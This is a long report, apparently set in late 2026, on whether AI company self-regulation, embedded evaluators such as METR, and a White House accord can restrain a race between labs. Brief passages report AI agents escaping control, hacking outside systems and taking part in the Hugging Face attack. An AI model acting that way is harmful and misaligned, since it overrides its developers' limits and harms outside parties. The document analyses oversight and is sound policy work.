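The clause about competitors weakened the framework. According to Fortune, OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and would announce it publicly. OpenAI also moved political persuasion out of the framework and into its rules for users. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

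Clauses like this make each company's safeguards depend on the least careful company. Suppose five developers, deciding independently, would each have a 90% chance of keeping a safeguard. The chance that all five keep it is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance that at least one drops it. That could allow all the others to drop it too.

The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause as well. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Better knowledge of the risks probably doesn't fully explain why four competitors all loosened the same costly promise. Companies do learn things that justify revising a policy, though, and some revisions have made these frameworks more detailed.

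### Conduct since the call to slow down

By July 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said they could support slowing or pausing development, but only if their competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time. The Future of Life Institute complained that nobody had committed to move first, so Amodei's September essay raised the question of whether anyone would.

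On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He explained that Anthropic now wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said no incident had prompted the delay.

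Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). It has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January wasn't good enough. The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, since one major flaw can matter more than thousands of minor ones.

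Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland thinks the delay will slow dangerous capabilities very little. The median effect in his group's model is two to three days, which he believes is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use better methods than a run in November could have.

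Both could be right, since Anthropic might lose a large part of its lead by delaying six weeks while giving the world only a few more days. But Amodei's main aim was to improve security and alignment before training, so the delay could be worthwhile if the next model is harder to steal and better aligned. Checking that would require access to the standard Anthropic set itself and its measurements before and after the delay, and someone outside the company to confirm those measurements. The embedded evaluators could confirm them if Anthropic lets them publish.

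The public saw no slowdown in October or November. Google presented Gemini 4 Argon in October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same month. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in *The Epoch Brief* that November, five points above the previous best. In September, Epoch had found that the record was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of progress at that rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2's score about a week later.

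These releases are weak evidence that the companies ignored their own warning. Companies usually start training a model months before they release it, so a decision in September to train more slowly would mostly affect releases in 2027. The release of Fable 5.2 doesn't conflict with the delay to its successor.

Still, each company could have held back a finished model. VandeHei and Allen reported that Amodei confirmed Anthropic had recently pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models. That is a further step towards pacing, but outsiders can't tell how large without seeing the old and new schedules. Anthropic also announced the training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, too late to affect the price at which it raised $81 billion (the sum is from Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

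OpenAI's record is harder to judge. It gave something up by pausing in September, but it was responding to an escaped agent, not slowing down generally. OpenAI's Altman and Google DeepMind's Hassabis both endorsed pacing without giving a speed or a date, so no release schedule could contradict them. Evidence as of early December suggests that Anthropic has begun to do what it called for, but it is unknown whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind have acted on what their leaders endorsed.

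Anthropic has also made a new, checkable pledge to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. He expects the training delay to have a far smaller effect. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and decides for itself which models advance the frontier. Checking the pledge would require knowing when each model finished training, when researchers first used it for capability work, and which models Anthropic exempted.

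## Judging whether self-regulation can be enough

Anthropic can withdraw its 14-day pledge at any time, a general weakness of self-regulation. Self-regulation has still been the White House's main response to AI risk since 29 September 2026, when six companies signed its accord and President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", as Basu reported. Other industries' very mixed results with self-regulation are the best evidence on whether it could work for AI.

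### The case for it

Companies can agree on rules much faster than legislatures can pass them. The six signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's September essay. Companies also know their models better than any government does, partly because they have not yet released the strongest ones. If Congress defined frontier models by a fixed amount of computing power, it might need years to amend the figure when it stopped making sense, whereas a company can correct its own threshold in an afternoon, though it can also weaken it just as quickly.

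Amodei also argues that one company can show that a responsible practice is possible, and that market pressure will then push its rivals to copy it. He calls this the "race to the top", which is different from a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can also adopt technical safety methods once Anthropic publishes them.

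Amodei doesn't name the practices or count the cases, but some publicly known cases fit. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. When Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

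However, these practices were cheap. A rival will copy a practice if the recruits and customers it attracts are worth more than it costs. That is easily true of publishing a document or giving six outsiders a desk, but slowing down could cost billions of dollars. Companies can also copy each other in weakening their safety practices, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta may have done when they all loosened their safety frameworks.

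Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company has the most influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. His argument could therefore justify almost any amount of racing by Anthropic. A good test would be whether any competitor copies Anthropic's six-week training delay.

### Why companies race when they would rather not

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between pacing and racing. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company.

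| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the main theoretical argument against relying on voluntary restraint.

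A penalty can change the result. Suppose the companies agree to pace, someone detects a company that breaks the agreement with probability *q*, and the offender then loses *F*. Racing against a company that paces now brings 5 − *qF* on average. Pacing is better if:

*qF* > 2

The penalty has to be more than 4 if monitors catch half of all violations, and more than 20 if they catch a tenth. Better monitoring therefore allows smaller penalties, but if the penalty is zero, even perfect monitoring doesn't change this calculation.

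Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish each other without a regulator. Each could pace until the other races, and then race forever. Suppose each company gives the next round a weight *w* relative to the present one, the round after that *w*², and so on. Pacing is then worth 3/(1 − *w*), while racing now is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so pacing is at least as good when *w* is 0.5 or more. This works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing, so outside evaluators are useful even when nobody can impose a fine. It also fails if a company thinks that one big lead could decide the contest, because later rounds would hardly matter. Recursive self-improvement makes companies more likely to think so.

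The result also changes if the companies fear a catastrophe. Suppose both lose 3 points whenever anyone races. A company now gets 3 by pacing and 2 by racing if its rival paces, and −3 by pacing and −2 by racing if its rival races. Each company wants to pace if it can be sure the other will, so reliable monitoring might be enough without any penalty. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described roughly this preference when they said they could support a slowdown if competitors joined it. But a competitor that doesn't share their fear still has the payoffs in the table, so racing remains its best choice.

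### What happened in other industries

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that their trade association required its members to adopt from 1989. During its first decade the programme had no compulsory outside audits and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

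Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested it in a study published in 2000. They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases to follow American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, then compared them with the level expected for its size and line of business. This let them see whether companies in the programme improved faster than those outside it.

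The members didn't improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies weren't assigned to the programme at random, so other differences between the two groups may have affected the result. But the result fits the theory that, without penalties, a company can benefit from the reputation that membership brings while doing little.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated in one study that the programme raised its members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, and in another that it reduced accidents by about two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages a company's own plant and makes the news, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people and attracts little attention. If AI companies behave in the same way, self-regulation should work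 better against failures that annoy customers than against risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

American nuclear operators have a better record of self-regulation. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect every plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other" in his 1994 history of INPO, because another serious accident anywhere could have finished the whole industry.

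Even so, INPO needed the government. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left in early 1988. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer across the industry in the 1980s and 1990s, but the commission was also tightening its supervision, so the improvement can't be credited to INPO alone.

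Stockbrokers have the most formal system. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, fines them and can expel them. It gets most of its money from the firms. The law requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to belong. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

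The SEC's oversight has mattered to self-regulation among stock dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC investigated, censured FINRA's predecessor in 1996 for failing to police those dealers, and made it spend another $100 million on enforcement. Outsiders could discover this failure because share prices were public, whereas much of the comparable evidence about AI is private.

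### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are meant to provide the monitoring that voluntary agreements usually lack. In Amodei's September plan, they would check whether a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment both during training and in finished models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto.

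But Anthropic controls much of the evidence. For METR's November assessment, the company could redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. On some questions, METR's verdict and that disclosure may be the best readers can get.

METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set. The disagreement was mild, but it is some evidence that METR doesn't just repeat what the company tells it.

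Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. This is a good rule, but read strictly, it would make Anthropic's own arrangement with Accenture hard to defend without safeguards. Accenture announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so it earns money when its clients adopt Claude.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the standards that apply to accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

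The disagreement published in November partly answers the charge that METR isn't independent. Anthropic would also attract a lot of suspicion if it threw METR out, which gives the evaluators some protection. But neither fact gives METR the power to make Anthropic change its behaviour.

Karpf is more worried about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects evaluators earning a fifth of that to apply for them eventually. If the same backers matched those salaries, the evaluators would have a different reason to be lenient. METR has relied on donations and has not charged developers for its evaluations, which avoids one conflict, but its staff may still want jobs at Anthropic later. It would help to bar evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after they evaluate it.

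An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects what they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them at random, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI companies could copy this system by paying into a common fund that chooses their evaluators. In Gujarat, however, the government required the audits and could punish polluters.

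Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf objects that banks admit supervisors because the law makes them, and thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts. His comparison illustrates how a financial conflict of interest can arise, since Enron paid Andersen for consulting as well as auditing. But it doesn't show that a legal requirement is enough, because the law already required Enron to have an audit. Congress responded to the scandal in 2002 by creating a new regulator for auditors and banning them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

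Even supervisors with legal powers can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of its problems but hadn't made it fix them in time. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports a similar point about AI from Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit. She said outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves, and that they also need agreed measurements, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and rules that make companies fix the problems the tests find.

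### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA that would test frontier models. Rubio-Licht cites CNN's reporting that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. The talks had started before Amodei's essay, so they weren't just a reaction to that week's alarm.

Each company now chooses its own tests and thresholds, so a shared testing body would make the results comparable. It could also update its tests every few months and pay enough to hire experts, both of which a government agency might struggle to do.

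But FINRA works because brokers must join it to legally do business with the public, and because the SEC supervises it. A private AI body would have neither advantage unless Congress acted. A developer that failed a test could leave the body or release the model anyway. Without a law behind it, Hassabis's body would be more like the early Responsible Care programme than FINRA.

Musk proposed in September that leading companies, including three or four Chinese developers, should test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the skills to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. OpenAI and Anthropic showed that this is possible when they tested some of each other's public models in 2025 and published the results.

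However, letting competitors examine an unreleased model would expose more secrets, and companies that test each other might start to soften their criticism. Accounting firms used to review one another's work under a scheme run by their own profession. In January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean report in one of these reviews.

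### The White House accord

Sundar Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for SpaceXAI and Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon aren't on the list, and neither is any Chinese developer. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official name for AI in general.) The text fits on one page and describes four layers of control, which Mascellino sets out:

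1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

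This structure is sensible and covers the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. But it mostly requires companies to have controls without specifying how good those controls must be. It also doesn't limit how fast anyone may improve a model, so a company could comply fully and still race as hard as before.

The internal layers also depend on executives heeding warnings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the internal team might have helped, if its members had been willing to overrule the chief executive.

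The accord includes no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories agreed only that it might eventually make sense to turn its terms into law. Amodei told reporters it was "a start". Zuckerberg said nearly the same, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026), and said the aim was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended. Sacks was more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

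The administration followed up with a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its plans for a working group on the accord and a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. The task force warned companies that it wouldn't tolerate late reports or poor repairs, but it didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. It also asked the president's science advisers, whose council Sacks co-chairs, for a report on AI risk.

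The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to the following deadlines at a meeting with the task force. The deadlines come from a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety |
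| End of December 2026 | Sign up an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | *Aim* to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

As the last row shows, the companies promised only to aim for the committees to meet, although The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reported that the committees "must" meet. The companies also promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, but set no date for the auditors to finish. So in January outsiders may be able to confirm that six companies have signed contracts with auditors, but not that anyone has found the controls adequate.

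Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord also doesn't set qualifications for auditors, define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude the most serious risks from the audit. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter standards, but anyone can confirm the gaps by reading the accord's terms.

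The government has some informal ways to punish a signatory. It can stop buying from the company, as Trump told federal agencies to do with Anthropic in February. But Anthropic was punished for refusing to drop limits on how the military could use its models, so that example would give other companies little reason to be more careful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might also bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to have met the accord's deadlines, but a company that openly abandoned its promise would probably escape.

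### The antitrust obstacle

AI companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, which a company slowing down alone doesn't. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually let competitors agree on technical standards, such as how to test a product. They are much more hostile to agreements that limit what competitors produce, and an agreement to release better models more slowly looks a lot like one.

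Good intentions may not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. An association of American engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider that argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could argue that their case is different because they would still compete on price and quality and were limiting a dangerous process, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

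Antitrust law has good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers had presented their cooperation as joint research for the public's benefit. They settled without admitting guilt and agreed not to restrict competition in that field. If rivals are allowed to agree on the pace of a technology, they can also use that permission to delay safety improvements or protect their profits.

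Amodei admits that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In September, Sacks refused to back an antitrust exemption. As an adviser, he couldn't have granted one anyway, since a general exemption would take an act of Congress. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the FTC, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, would help lead the task force. That might make prosecution less likely for anything the task force encourages, but private parties can also sue.

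Sacks's refusal is hard to defend if the problem resembles the payoff table, because it stops companies that would all prefer to pace development from promising each other to do so. An exemption could also be limited. In 2020 the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It supervised their meetings, and companies that followed the agreed plan gained a defence against antitrust claims. A similar arrangement for AI could cover security and limits on recursive self-improvement but exclude prices and customers.

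The companies can also lawfully ask for legislation together. American courts generally protect joint lobbying even when the resulting law would reduce competition. A speed limit set by Congress would also bind companies that never wanted an agreement.

### Who should set the pace?

*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution, is by Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama. He thinks AI laboratories should make decisions in the public interest. A company's directors normally answer to its shareholders, so even an honest and competent company may accept a risk that the public would refuse.

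Defenders of self-regulation usually reply that government is too slow and knows too little. In 2020, Wheeler, Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman tried to meet that objection by proposing a federal agency for digital platforms. Industry and public representatives would draft codes of conduct together, drawing on companies' expertise, and the agency would approve and enforce them. The body Hassabis says he wants would be quite close to this if a government agency oversaw it.

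Karpf argues that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace. He objects that Anthropic's proposals suit Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise them when they get in its way. The history of its pause commitment supports that expectation. But he goes too far when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In the essay Karpf was criticising, Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and in November he asked Congress for legal speed limits. Karpf could still object to a company having so much influence over the text of the law.

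Others think that companies need neither a law nor an agreement to act. ABC News observed that the leading developers could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. In mid-September, TechRadar complained in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that nobody had named a future model that pacing would delay.

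The claim that companies can act alone is correct, because Anthropic has since delayed a model and OpenAI paused some of its work in September. Acting alone can also make a company's own models safer, which is worthwhile. But it doesn't make other companies' models safer, and the extra time it gives the company is at most its lead over competitors. Restraint by one company is therefore a poor response to a race among several, though it is reasonable when the problem is a single careless laboratory.

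### Conditions for success

Nuclear operators and brokers had advantages that the early chemical programme mostly lacked. AI companies have some of them.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does AI meet it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Every company that matters takes part | Nuclear power, brokerage | Partly. Six companies signed the accord, but Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers are outside it |
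| One company's failure hurts the others | Nuclear power | Partly. The Hugging Face attack brought scrutiny to the whole industry, but rivals can also win a careless company's customers |
| Outsiders can measure the results | Brokerage | Partly. They can test public models for cheating, but nobody has an agreed measure of alignment |
| Inspectors have deep access and don't depend on the company | Nuclear power | Partly. Anthropic has admitted METR but can end its access |
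| Companies expect to deal with each other for many years | Nuclear power, brokerage | Doubtful, if they think recursive self-improvement will soon decide the race |
| The law allows the agreement | Nuclear power, brokerage | Probably for testing standards, but doubtful for limits on pace |
| Rule-breakers pay a penalty they can't avoid | Nuclear power, brokerage | No. The accord has no penalties |
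| A government agency can step in when the industry fails | Nuclear power, brokerage | Mostly no. Some laws bind developers, but no agency has the power to enforce the accord |

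## Measuring the effect on public opinion

Voters may influence whether the White House accord stays voluntary, so Huang and Amodei both have reasons to care what the public believes. Polls can measure what people think about AI risk and whom they trust. But to learn whether company statements changed anyone's mind, researchers have to compare people who heard a statement with similar people who didn't, a comparison that news reports about polls often leave out.

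### What Americans think about the risk

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, began a poll 12 days after Amodei's September essay. In that poll, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% of adults thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

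Answers about catastrophe depend much more on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, took this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. That is probably true, but the result is weak evidence of how large they think the risk is, because people can be concerned about something they consider very unlikely, such as a house fire.

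When the magazine The Argument asked voters about likelihood instead, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A writer could therefore use 73%, 27% or 6% to describe how worried Americans are, and each figure would be correct for the question asked.

Offering a middle answer also changes the result. Gallup (2026) let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac offered only "more harm" or "more good", and a majority chose "more harm". Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) uses a question that let people say they were equally concerned and excited.

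In this table, quotation marks enclose the pollsters' exact words.

| Question | Poll, all in 2026 | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | 64% too quickly, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Quinnipiac, published 30 September, adults | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
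| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | The Argument, 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |
| Does "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" concern or excite you more? | Pew, 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally |
| Does AI do more harm than good? | Gallup, 4–11 May, 3,270 adults | 39% more harm, 9% more good, 52% equal |
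| Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | Quinnipiac, published 30 September, adults | 53% more harm, 34% more good |

The pollsters found more pessimists than optimists whichever question they used. Roser found the same in five surveys that recruited people at random. He left out polls of volunteers who sign up online because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. YouGov, which has asked about AI and extinction for longer than most pollsters, also relies on volunteers. It weights their answers to match the population, but its figures are more useful for tracking one question over time than for estimating exactly how many people are worried.

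### Regulation and trust

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In early October, 66% wanted more and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but 61% of its Republican respondents also wanted more regulation. Earlier, in February and March, 65% of 1,330 adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

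Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% agreed. People often support a rule until they hear its drawbacks, so this is better evidence of real support than answers to a question that mentions only benefits. But Quinnipiac didn't mention the drawback that President Trump emphasises, losing ground to China, which might have changed some people's answers. Support for stopping was much weaker. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that people preferred slowing AI down to stopping it.

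Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 45% did not trust them at all, 29% trusted them "not so much" and 3% trusted them a lot. According to Semafor, a Gallup survey found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. When Navigator let people pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies.

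The public doesn't trust the government much more. In a Fox News poll from January, 36% of voters were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Many people evidently want the government to regulate AI but don't expect it to do so well.

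In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) describes a similar distrust among investors and officials. Some of them also doubt the safety groups that would check the companies, because those groups employ former Anthropic and OpenAI staff. This helps explain why the choice of evaluators has been so contentious, but Olson's reporting covers a small group of influential people and can't be added to the poll results.

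None of these trust questions distinguishes between Amodei and Huang. Someone who answers "none at all" may think the leaders exaggerate the danger or that they hide it. People can also believe a speaker they distrust. For example, someone who distrusts Altman could be more alarmed because even he wants to slow down.

### Did the September warnings change opinion?

Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) presented a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans were accepting AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) was more careful, saying only that about two-thirds of people saw at least a moderate risk "in the wake of" the warnings. A single poll taken after the warnings can't show that they persuaded anyone, since people might have given the same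 answers before them.

In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% expected more harm. A late September poll asked the same question after the Hugging Face attack and the chief executives' call to slow down, and 53% expected more harm. A two-point difference is well within sampling error for polls the size of the March one, which surveyed 1,397 people, so the industry's warnings had no visible effect on answers to this question.

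They may have had more effect on how important people think AI is. Navigator asks Americans to choose five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. The rise began before Amodei's essay but sped up around that time. The midterm campaign was also under way in those weeks, with AI data centres a prominent issue in some races, and there was continuing news about rogue agents. Navigator's figures can't separate Amodei's influence from any of these.

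Pew's newest survey, of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, suggests that people had other concerns. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more Americans than before worried about AI moving too fast, but also that negative expectations about its effects on the environment and on schools had risen sharply, especially among young adults. Warnings about a swarm taking over the internet seem unlikely to have made people worry about schools.

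Opinion of AI had also begun to worsen well before September. Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026, close to its 2023 level of 40%. Earlier warnings, including Amodei's forecast about office jobs, might have contributed, but so might bad experiences with chatbots or higher electricity bills.

Comparing different pollsters would produce a misleading trend. Fox News found in January that 59% of voters thought AI was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% of adults in May, and AP-NORC at 64% in September. The figures probably differ because the pollsters reached different kinds of people in different ways, rather than because alarm surged in spring and then fell after the industry's leaders called for a slowdown.

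The growing gap between liberals and conservatives is also hard to explain by executives' warnings alone. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Both groups could hear the same executives, so something else must have affected their responses. One plausible explanation is that people took their cue from politicians, since a Republican president was promoting AI and opposing a slowdown.

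### Is a change bigger than sampling error?

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in total. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk. In November, YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question, and 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, or 43% in total.

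Concern seems to have fallen by three points despite the most famous warning of the year. To see whether chance could explain the fall, start with the standard error of the difference between two independent polls:

SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes:

SE = √( 0.46 × 0.54/20,810 + 0.43 × 0.57/1,989 ) ≈ 0.0116

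The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 2.3 points. Almost all of it comes from the smaller poll, so the very large April sample does little to reduce it. A fall of three points exceeds that margin and looks real.

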